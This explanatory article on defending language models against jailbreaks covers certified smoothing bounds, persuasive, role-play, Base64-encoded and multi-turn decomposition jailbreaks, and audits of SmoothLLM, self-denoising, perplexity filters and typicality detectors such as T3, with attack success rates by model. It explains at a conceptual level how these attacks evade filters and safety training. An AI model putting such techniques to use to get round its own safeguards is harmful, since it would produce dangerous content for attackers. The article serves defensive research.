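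Suppose a detector scores each text from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The system masks each token of a prompt $x$ independently with probability $b$, and $g(x)$ is the detector's average score over these random maskings. An attacker replaces $d$ tokens to make a new prompt $x'$. With probability $b^d$, the masks cover all $d$ of those positions, so the masked versions of $x$ and $x'$ are identical and get the same score.

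Now split the original average into two parts, $g(x) = A + B$. Part $A$ comes from the cases where the masks hide every changed position, and $B$ comes from all the others. The new prompt's average also includes $A$, and the rest of it can't be negative. Since scores never exceed 1, $B$ is at most the probability of the other cases, $1-b^d$. Therefore

$$g(x') \;\ge\; A \;=\; g(x) - B \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-b^d).$$

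However cleverly the attacker chooses the replacements, the score can't fall by more than $1-b^d$.

Suppose the system masks 90% of tokens, the original prompt scores 0.99, and the system blocks anything that scores at least 0.5. After six replacements, the score is at least

$$0.99 - (1 - 0.9^6) \approx 0.52,$$

so the system still blocks the prompt. After seven, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.47, which is too low. The certificate therefore covers six tokens.

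A real detector would struggle to reach 0.99 when it receives only one token in ten. Chen and colleagues point out that if a request is harmful only because of $K$ particular tokens, the masks hide all of them with probability $b^K$. A detector that responds to meaning should then detect no harm, so its average score is at most $1-b^K$. With 90% masking and two essential tokens, such as an action and its target, that limit is 0.19. A score of 0.99 would require at least 44 essential tokens. Masking fewer tokens makes the harmful meaning easier to detect but shrinks the certificate. With the same score and threshold but half the tokens masked, the certificate covers no replacements.

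Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a higher minimum from the original score without knowing more about the detector, so better mathematics alone can't remove this tradeoff.

### What the certified averages cover

Random replacement has a similar but more complicated proof. Chen and colleagues calculated certificates for 50 harmful requests, using language models instructed to act as safety detectors. When each token had a 10% chance of being replaced, the GPT-4o detector's certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. In a separate test of suffixes, with a 25% chance of replacement, a Llama-3-8B detector's certificate covered 6.41.

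The first figure is close to the most that anyone could expect. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens would have to be removed from each request to make it harmless. From this they estimated that a detector that follows meaning could tolerate an average of 2.12 arbitrary changes. The gap between the certificate and this estimated limit grew with length. When they repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60 changes, but the certificate for Llama-3-8B with a 25% replacement rate covered only 6.62.

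Both certified averages depend on an extremely low threshold. The system treats a prompt as harmful if its average score is at least 0.000046, so the detector needs to flag only about one noisy copy in 22,000. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero in the settings that Chen and colleagues checked. This is because, under the masking formula, replacing one token at 10% masking can lower the score by up to 0.9, so an original score below 1 does not guarantee a score of at least 0.1 after the replacement.

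Such a low threshold makes false alarms more likely, because even rare detector mistakes on a harmless prompt can reach it. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they caution that this doesn't establish the false-alarm rate for prompts in general. Measuring such small scores also takes a lot of computation. They ran the detector on a million noisy copies of each request, and a working system would need tens of thousands of copies to expect even one flag for a request at the threshold.

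Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, added padding at the end, and applied noise to everything after the fixed part. The certificate covers up to 6.41 token replacements within that noisy region, which isn't the same as withstanding a suffix of that length. It is far too small to cover the 20-token suffixes in their own attacks.

These certificates apply to the detector, not to the protected model's answer. They guarantee that the detector will keep flagging a harmful prompt after a few changes, but only if it flagged the original. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify the answer, using a judge that decides whether each response is safe, but they expect this to be difficult in practice.

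### Certified image denoising

The method comes from image classification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses Gaussian noise strong enough to drown out an attacker's small changes to a picture. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct label wins a share $p$ of the votes, an attacker who moves the picture a straight-line distance $r$ can reduce that share to no less than

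$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the correct label keeps its majority up to a distance of about 1.16.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) adds a purifier to this method by having a diffusion model denoise each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The model denoises in a single step because classifiers did worse on pictures denoised in many steps. The likely reason is that each extra step adds noise that destroys information. On ImageNet, the method certified correct labels for 71.1% of pictures at a distance of 0.5 and 13.1% at a distance of 3. Apart from a small statistical uncertainty, these figures hold against every attack within the stated distance, even if the attacker knows everything about the purifier except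 the random noise.

The distances are small. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each color value by about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacks on DiffPure could move every value by four steps, a distance of about 6 in total.

Even so, the image certificate is more useful than the text one. It covers the label the user receives, and it uses an ordinary majority vote instead of a threshold near zero. Small changes to a picture rarely alter what it shows, but one new word can reverse a request's meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also notes that Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to words, so text defenses must use other noise, such as deletion or masking.

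### Small edits and complete rewording

A certificate for text applies to prompts that differ from a particular harmful request in only a few positions. Chen and colleagues' certificates don't cover insertions or deletions. Adding a single word at the start shifts every later token by one position, so almost every position changes even though the request stays the same.

A jailbreak writer can also recast the same question as a scene in a story, a list of instructions or a message in another language, leaving almost no token in its original place. The detector may still recognize the new version as harmful, but the certificate for the original wording does not guarantee it.

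## Persuasive and fluent jailbreaks

Giving reasons for a harmful request can get an aligned model to answer it. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, rewrote harmful requests as persuasive messages and measured how often several models complied. They tested a range of defenses but left out perplexity filters because their messages were coherent and had low perplexity. If low perplexity does not indicate whether a request is safe, a purifier that makes prompts more ordinary has nothing to correct in these messages.

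### Forty persuasion techniques

Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and grouped them into 13 strategies. For example, a user might argue logically for the request (logical appeal) or claim to be someone else, such as a forensic scientist who needs the answer for work (misrepresentation). *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a later taxonomy of jailbreaks, condenses the techniques most relevant to jailbreaking into six categories.

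Aligned models often refused to write persuasive versions of harmful requests, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write them. For their first test, they wrote 42 harmful requests in 14 risk categories and generated 20 versions of each request with each persuasion technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. They sent these to an ordinary copy of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

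GPT-3.5 refused all 42 plain requests but complied with some persuasive versions in every category. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats worked poorly. The best technique varied by category, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. But each combination of technique and category covers only three requests, so the finer differences may not be reliable.

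In the second test, each trial went through the 40 techniques until one worked. The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench requests that succeeded within three trials, alongside results for GCG, the search that produces gibberish suffixes.

| Model | Persuasion | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% |

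Within ten trials, persuasive prompts succeeded on 92% to 94% of requests to the Llama and GPT models. These rates partly reflect repeated attempts. Three trials alone allow up to 120 prompts per request, and if each prompt had an independent 2% chance of working, about 91% of requests would succeed within that limit.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. Their evidence is thin. After three trials, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for only one more request out of 50 than on GPT-3.5, and after ten trials it had worked on GPT-3.5 for one more. It also never worked on Claude, so not every capable model of the time was susceptible.

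### How newer models respond

All of those models date from 2023, and the strongest current models refuse far more often. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with one persuasive version of each of 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. The table also shows results for TAP, the attack that repeatedly rewrites its messages and did best against Google's paraphraser.

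| Model | One persuasive message | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

Persuasion worked most often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, where the success rate reached 45.6% on requests about psychological manipulation. But Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so better prompts may explain part of the increase. The rates also aren't comparable with those from 2024, because Zeng and colleagues could try each request hundreds of times. A determined user could do the same today. Even a success rate of 0.42% on 7,826 requests means 33 harmful answers.

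*ADVERSA* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in which the attacker's first message presented the request as graduate research. Five conversations per model are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a plausible reason is sometimes still enough on its own.

Persuasive prompts also transfer well between models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated them using four small open-weight models and sent them unchanged to ten other models, some newer or much larger. On average, 69.9% succeeded, compared with 18.4% for a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests. An attacker can therefore prepare prompts on a private computer, without sending the target system many suspicious drafts.

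Gibberish suffixes have become less effective than readable jailbreaks. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu et al., 2026) tested nine published attacks on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. GCG, which generates gibberish suffixes, failed on all 50 requests, while AutoDAN's readable templates succeeded on 76% and TAP on 40%. On this model, a perplexity filter would mainly stop an attack that the model already resists.

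### Perplexity and success side by side

Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured the perplexity of jailbreak prompts and how often the prompts worked. They had a model without safety training rewrite 520 AdvBench requests using seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as scarcity and authority. They computed perplexity with GPT-2. The last column of the table gives the average success rate across six open-weight models.

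| Prompt | Perplexity | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Request followed by "Sure, here's" | 52.5 | 12.9% |
| GCG suffix | 15,896 | 15.8% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting | 45.1 | 70.0% |
| Logical appeal, after Zeng and colleagues | 26.7 | 48.3% |
| Cialdini's principles | 23.6 | 45.2% |

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would catch typical GCG prompts and miss everything else in the table. A threshold low enough to catch the persuasive prompts would also reject most nearly plain requests and a lot of harmless text. Lower perplexity doesn't make a prompt more dangerous, since PAIR's prompts had higher perplexity than the persuasive ones but succeeded more often. *Papillon* (2024), whose attack writes short role-play scenes, reports an average perplexity of 34.6, below the filter threshold of 58.8.

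There are two reasons to be cautious about the success rates in the table. An attack based on Cialdini's principles counted as successful if any of its seven versions worked, while the nearly plain request got only one attempt. Many successful attacks also produced answers of little use to the attacker. On Llama-2, the persuasive prompts succeeded 28% of the time, but a separate grader rated the usefulness of the answers at an average of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

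Persuasion can lower a prompt's perplexity, just as padding hides gibberish, because the added sentences are often easier to predict than the request. If a blunt request has 15 tokens and a perplexity of 50, adding 60 tokens of polite explanation with a perplexity of 20 lowers the whole prompt's perplexity to about 24. The request is still as harmful, and a model may be more likely to answer it.

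Perplexity measures how predictable each word is given the words before it. It doesn't measure what someone could do with the answer, which is what makes a request dangerous. Dangerous requests can have high perplexity when an attack uses strange text, as GCG does. But perplexity can't distinguish a poisoner's question from a chemistry teacher's if both write in the same style.

Persuasive jailbreaks may even work because ordinary training data contains so much persuasion. Zeng and colleagues point out that language models learn from text full of arguments, appeals and sales pitches, citing more than 1.5 million appearances of the word "persuasion" in C4, a widely used training corpus. This is a crude measure, since a text can persuade without using the word, but few would doubt that persuasive writing is common. A persuasive jailbreak can thus be typical of the broad training data but unlike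 the examples from which the model learned to refuse.

### Reducing a prompt to its core question

Zeng and colleagues tried existing defenses on the persuasive prompts from their ten-trial test, then designed three of their own. One is a system prompt, a standing instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded. In the other two, a second language model summarizes the user's message and passes on only the summary. The table shows attack success rates and, where available, GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a test of ordinary conversation graded out of 10.

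| Defense | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Random character swaps | 92% | 76% | 80% | not reported |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt against persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a trained summarizer | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

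GPT-4 still complied with 60% of requests after paraphrasing. In one example, the attacker described the suffering caused by homemade bombs before asking how they work. The paraphrase replaced many of the words but kept the emotional appeal, and GPT-4 answered. The trained summarizer removed the appeal and reduced the prompt to a one-sentence request for bomb-making instructions, which GPT-4 refused.

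The summarizer could do this because Zeng and colleagues had trained it on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them. They added harmless instructions to the training data so that it wouldn't find a harmful request in every message. An ordinary paraphraser, by contrast, should keep everything the user meant, including the user's reasons.

A summary protects the model because it exposes the request in a form that refusal training covers, not because it is more probable text. In the measurements by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, nearly plain requests had about twice the perplexity of persuasive ones, so stripping away the persuasion probably makes the text less predictable per token. A summary has a higher total probability only because it has fewer token probabilities to multiply. The same summarizer also cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR to 8% or less on all three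 models, although GCG's prompts look nothing like persuasive prose.

Evidence from splitting words into unusual tokens supports the same conclusion. Splitting makes the input less ordinary, yet it stopped more attacks on Llama-2 than paraphrasing did. It did worse than paraphrasing on the GPT models, perhaps because they were better at parsing the split text.

The trained summarizer lowered GPT-4's score by about a quarter, which isn't surprising because it discards most of what users write. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks for three specific changes needs the model to read the contract. The system prompt barely lowered the score, but with it GPT-4 still complied with 38% of the harmful requests.

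The 2% success rate is also likely an underestimate. The summarizer had learned from prompts built with the same 40 techniques, and nobody designed new prompts to get past it. An attacker could look for a request whose accurate summary sounds harmless, or address instructions to the summarizer. Like paraphrasing, summarizing fails if the protected model would answer the plain request.

Mia and colleagues got a much better result for paraphrasing. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average success rate of their nine attacks from 34% to 0.67%, and no attack exceeded 2%. However, the attacks had not been adapted to the paraphraser, and the share of harmless prompts that the system wholly or partly refused rose from 8% to 33.2%. Those prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless questions are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the increase would probably be smaller in everyday use. Still, paraphrasing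 may have stopped attacks partly by making the system refuse more prompts of every kind.

Paraphrasing also raised compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.7% to 10.4% on a small Qwen model. Persuasive jailbreaks are themselves paraphrases of blunt requests, so a paraphraser that softens a blunt request may do some of the rewording an attacker would otherwise do.

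### Six defenses against public jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tests whether defenses designed for odd strings can stop fluent jailbreaks. The auditors collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and academic papers, and wrote some themselves. Most use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical situations. The auditors define a semantic jailbreak as one that reads like ordinary text and has no short passage that could be removed to stop it from working.

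They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what they expected to see if each defense's main assumption failed. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers, and three people checked a sample of its decisions.

Five of the six defenses handle single prompts. They include SmoothLLM, self-denoising and a perplexity filter, all of which had done well against GCG. Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt in seven ways that should preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing, summarizing, translating or changing the tense, and takes a vote on the results. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, in case a jailbreak suffix is hiding a recognizable request.

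With no defense applied, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused every prompt, so nearly all the successful attacks were on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoising | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
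| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% | 11.53% |

The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. Mura and colleagues similarly found in their work on LatentBreak that a filter could catch almost every suffix and still miss reworded requests. But 3,000 overstates the size of the test. The records come from 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds, and a filter that flags nothing at its strictest threshold will flag nothing at the looser ones. If one reference model scored all the prompts, the filter made only 100 separate decisions. The success rates also imply that 260 of the 346 jailbreaks were on Granite.

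The auditors also count 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic", without explaining how it differs from the perplexity test or why they don't count these records as alarms. The figures leave little doubt that checking for high perplexity failed to reveal these jailbreaks, but they don't fully describe what the filter did.

Semantic smoothing can't remove these attacks without changing what the prompt means. An accurate translation of a role-play scenario keeps the scenario. Some of the seven rewrites are summaries, but a summary that preserves the whole prompt's meaning will also include the scenario, whereas Zeng and colleagues' summarizer had learned to leave it out.

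Voting doesn't help if the attack still works in most copies. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of producing a harmful answer, a majority of seven will do so 71% of the time. At a 30% chance per copy, the figure falls to 13%. A vote therefore strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely. The auditors found that copies of the same prompt tended to agree, producing either mostly safe or mostly harmful answers.

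The increases under semantic smoothing, from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite, are small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that smoothing gave no measurable protection than that it made the models worse.

### How a denoiser rebuilds an attack

Self-denoising hides 30% of the words in each copy of a prompt and asks the protected model to fill the gaps. Writing $x_V$ for the visible words and $x_M$ for the hidden ones, the model looks for something close to

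$$\hat{x}_M = \arg\max_{x_M}\; p(x_M \mid x_V),$$

the likeliest words given the surrounding text. This is purification in a pure form, because each gap gets the words that fit best.

When fragments of a GCG suffix are masked, the model can infer almost nothing about them from the visible text. It fills the gaps with something more sensible, which destroys the exact string the attack needs. A role-play jailbreak is coherent, so the model can infer what the attacker wrote from the words around a gap. If the prompt describes a character who ignores all rules and the mask hides "ignores", the model can easily restore the word from the rest of the scene.

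Repetition makes the attack even harder to remove. Suppose a prompt says in three places that the character has no restrictions, and hiding one key word in each place would remove the idea. With 30% masking, the chance of hiding all three words is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. In the other 97% of copies, at least one statement survives and can help the model restore the rest. Masking 90% of the words would hide all three 73% of the time, but it would also destroy most honest requests.

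Image purifiers have the same weakness against changes that keep a picture looking natural. Both kinds of purifier remove the parts of an input that are unlikely given the rest, and a fluent attack can be as likely as any other part of the prompt.

The audit supports this explanation only indirectly, because the auditors report how often the attacks succeeded, not how closely the restored prompts matched the originals. Self-denoising also halved the success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. The auditors suggest that masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play for Granite to refuse. On Phi-4 the success rate rose from 24% to 36%, an increase just short of statistical significance. These rates exclude 43 of the 600 runs, which ended in errors.

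Denoising can change a prompt in ways that affect one model but not another. That would explain why the defense had no consistent effect, although directly comparing the prompts before and after denoising would be better evidence.

### How much of the difference is noise

The perplexity filter's results happen to provide a check on the audit's precision. The filter never flagged a prompt, so the models should have given harmful answers about as often as they did with no defense. But the success rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma. The unexplained token-ratio rule might have caused the drop by blocking some prompts, but blocking prompts can't raise the success rate on Gemma. Random variation in the models' answers is a more likely cause, perhaps along with mistakes by the classifier that judged those answers.

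Erase-and-Check raises the same doubt. Its designers describe a defense that can block a prompt but doesn't change the prompts it lets through. Yet attack success on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%, which is hard to attribute to a defense that can only block prompts.

This weakens one of the audit's most striking claims, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. The rise in successful attacks from 24% to 38% is statistically significant by the auditors' test, which gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a difference this large. But with the perplexity filter, successes fell from 24 to 11 in 100 prompts even though the filter flagged none of them, and the same test gives that fall a probability of about 2%. The auditors compared 30 combinations of model and defense without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one or two apparently significant results could easily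 be due to chance. They propose that random typos disturb the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse. This is plausible, since unusual token splits had a similar effect on Vicuna in earlier tests. Running the undefended prompts several times would show whether the rise is real.

The averages are even less informative, and ranking the defenses by them would be a mistake. They range from 10.66% to 16.00%, within 2.7 points of the undefended rate, and the silent filter alone moved the average by 1.8 points. Still, none of the five defenses consistently protected the two models that needed protection.

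Erase-and-Check's success rate was exactly 13.16% whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The auditors conclude that the attack does not depend on any particular stretch at the end of the prompt, as their definition of a semantic jailbreak predicts. But new answers for each setting would probably have varied a little, as they did elsewhere. The exact match suggests that the three settings shared the same answers, which would make them a single test.

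The choice of prompts limits the audit in two ways. The jailbreaks had circulated publicly, so developers may have trained their models on them, which could be why four models refused them all. A defense can't show any benefit on a model that already refuses every prompt, so the evidence about protection comes from only two models. The auditors also didn't adapt the prompts to any defense, which made the test easier for the defenses. An attacker who knew about the paraphraser or the vote would probably do better.

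Those four models refused 100 known prompts but were still unsafe in conversation. To test the sixth defense, a monitor that reads the whole conversation after each message, the auditors used attacks that split a harmful goal into four innocent-looking turns. These attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations, with success rates of 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1, 34.9% on Qwen, 21.0% on Gemma and 5.0% on OLMo. Testing each message's perplexity wouldn't help here, because each message can be an ordinary question.

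The monitor keeps a running total of how harmful the conversation looks and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. It flagged 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so alarms were slightly more common when no jailbreak had occurred. The method's designers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. However, the auditors chose their own rule for adding up the scores, and they pooled results from a simple keyword scorer with those from a language model. A keyword scorer is likely to miss harmful requests in polite wording, so the pooled results may understate how well a monitor that follows the conversation's meaning would do.

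## Judging whether a prompt's meaning is typical

A persuasive jailbreak uses ordinary words for an unusual purpose, so a perplexity filter, which checks only the words, misses it. A detector could instead compare a prompt's meaning with that of requests the developer considers acceptable, and flag the prompt if it is far from all of them, even if its wording is ordinary. This requires a definition of "normal", and high probability is a poor one.

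### Likelihood and typicality

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is about 0.13. The tosses will therefore often produce about ten tails and almost never produce 100 heads.

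Information theorists call a sequence typical if its average surprise per toss is close to the coin's entropy $H$, which is the surprise to expect in the long run:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H\right| \le \epsilon.$$

For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy $H$ is about 0.47 bits per flip. A sequence of 100 flips with ten tails has an average surprisal of exactly $H$, while 100 heads averages only 0.15 bits. An input can therefore be atypical because it is too probable.

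Real image models show a similar gap between likelihood and normality. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a much higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464 (lower means more likely), yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number. A PixelCNN, the type of model PixelDefend used to measure whether images were normal, also assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood.

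*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every group of ten, with about 1% false alarms. But the test can't distinguish two kinds of input that have the same likelihood. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods, and the test flagged only 1% of groups of 25. The need for groups is also a problem for a chatbot, which has to judge each prompt as it arrives.

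Researchers disagree about why likelihood fails. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame the difference between likely and typical inputs, and others blame errors in the fitted models. A third group argues that likelihood depends mostly on fine visual detail, which very different sets of pictures can share. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that probability density depends on how one represents the data. For example, if a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all values in that range have the same density. If someone records its square instead, values near 0 have the highest density, even though the data haven't changed. This affects any density that a detector estimates from numerical representations of meaning, but not the probabilities of text tokens.

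### Typical of what?

A developer also has to decide which distribution a prompt should be typical of. Perplexity filters compare prompts with something close to all text, which contains plenty of persuasion, fiction and chemistry, so a fluent jailbreak looks typical.

Refusal training covers a much narrower set of prompts than pretraining, so a model may understand a harmful request without having learned to refuse it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization.

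They tested it with 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. When the requests were in plain English, the rates were 3% and 0%. The less capable GPT-3.5 complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them. These models are old, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers the same explanation for newer compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

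Translating or plainly restating such a prompt should help, because the model then receives a request of the kind it has learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues didn't test this, but GPT-4 refused 94% of their plain requests and Claude refused all of them, which suggests what a perfect decoder could achieve. Such a decoder would have to understand everything the protected model understands. This is also why Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

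Besides unfamiliar inputs, Wei and colleagues describe the problem of competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt in familiar language can make these goals conflict. Restating the prompt may still help if it removes the instructions that create the conflict, as Zeng and colleagues' trained summarizer did with persuasive appeals.

Requests that a developer considers acceptable are yet another set. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is typical of refusal training but not of acceptable use. A rewriter used for purification should move a harmful request toward the plain wording that the model has learned to refuse. If it moved the request toward acceptable ones, it would either change what the user asked for or make the same request look innocent, which is what a jailbreak writer tries to do. Acceptable requests are a better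 reference for a filter, which only measures a prompt's distance from them.

### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a filter of this kind, called T3. It learns only from acceptable prompts, so developers don't have to anticipate what future attacks will look like. T3 works as follows:

1. Collect acceptable prompts. The main tests used about 40,000, taken from public collections of instructions and conversations for training chatbots.
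2. Run every prompt through three embedding models. Each one turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings get nearby points.
3. Describe where a prompt lies with four statistics in each space. Two show whether it falls inside the neighborhoods of acceptable prompts, and inside how many. The other two show how many acceptable prompts fall inside its own neighborhood, and whether any do.
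4. Calculate these 12 numbers for acceptable prompts and fit a density estimate to them. One version of T3 uses a mixture of bell curves, and another uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data.
5. Score each new prompt by how poorly its 12 numbers fit the estimate, and flag it if the score passes a threshold.

T3 never calculates the probability of a prompt's words, so making them predictable does not by itself help an attacker. T3 came close to its full performance with only about 1,000 acceptable prompts, and checking a small model's answers as the model generated them added at most 6% to the running time.

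### What the benchmarks measure

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks, which cover toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks, harmful prompts in many languages and excessive refusal. They report up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialized safety models, which learn from labeled examples of harm. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, they report a false alarm rate of 2.0% for T3 and 75.2% for DuoGuard, one of the specialized models.

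The size of T3's improvement depends heavily on which system it is compared with. On another set of tweets, T3's rate was 3.5%. The safety models DuoGuard and PolyGuard had rates of 61.7% and 22.2%, and the commercial Perspective API had a rate of 10.7%. T3's rate was therefore about 3 to 18 times lower.

The false-alarm rates that Ganguly and colleagues report probably don't measure false alarms. They define the rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. In a test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, the reported rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but again no whole number of the safe ones.

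The figures look like the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed while letting through 95% of safe ones. If so, every filter in the comparison flagged about 5% of safe prompts, and T3 did better by missing fewer harmful ones. At that rate, a service that handles a million safe prompts a day would get about 50,000 false alarms.

AUROC avoids this confusion. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing would score 50%. The table compares PolyGuard with the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine.

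| Harmful prompts from | T3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 78.3% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 86.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 80.7% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 80.1% |

T3 detected offensive tweets almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful prompts tend to read like ordinary questions. It probably did well on tweets partly because the safe texts in these tests were mostly instructions for a chatbot. Tweets are written differently from instructions, so T3 could separate the two without recognizing that a tweet was offensive. Scoring a few thousand friendly tweets would show how much of its success came from this difference in form.

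Detectors that learn from harmful examples seem to do better on the difficult cases. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also measures distances between embeddings, but first adjusts the embedding model to push harmful and harmless examples apart. Its AUROC was 87.7% on questions and answers from BeaverTails and 98.6% on WildGuardMix, a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. T3 scored 88.8% on the human-labeled part of WildGuardMix. The tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that embedding-based detectors find harm more easily after training on examples of it.

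T3's results across languages have the same kind of weakness as its results on tweets. Ganguly and colleagues tested harmful prompts in more than 14 languages against what they describe as an English reference set. On one of the two benchmarks, AUROC stayed between 97.7% and 98.2% in every language. But they didn't report how many harmless prompts T3 flagged in each language, and a filter that flagged every prompt in Polish or Hindi would also catch all the harmful ones.

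### A lone attack among ordinary prompts

T3's score for a prompt also depends on the other prompts being tested. The filter makes the prompt's neighborhood just large enough to include a fixed number of them. In a benchmark with hundreds of similar harmful prompts, those prompts lie close together, so their neighborhoods are small. These neighborhoods contain few acceptable prompts, which lets the filter detect the harmful ones.

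If an attack arrived alone among ordinary prompts, its neighborhood would be much larger, because it would have to extend far enough to include several of them. A neighborhood that contains several ordinary test prompts should also contain about the usual number of acceptable reference prompts, so two of T3's four statistics would look normal, however strange the attack was.

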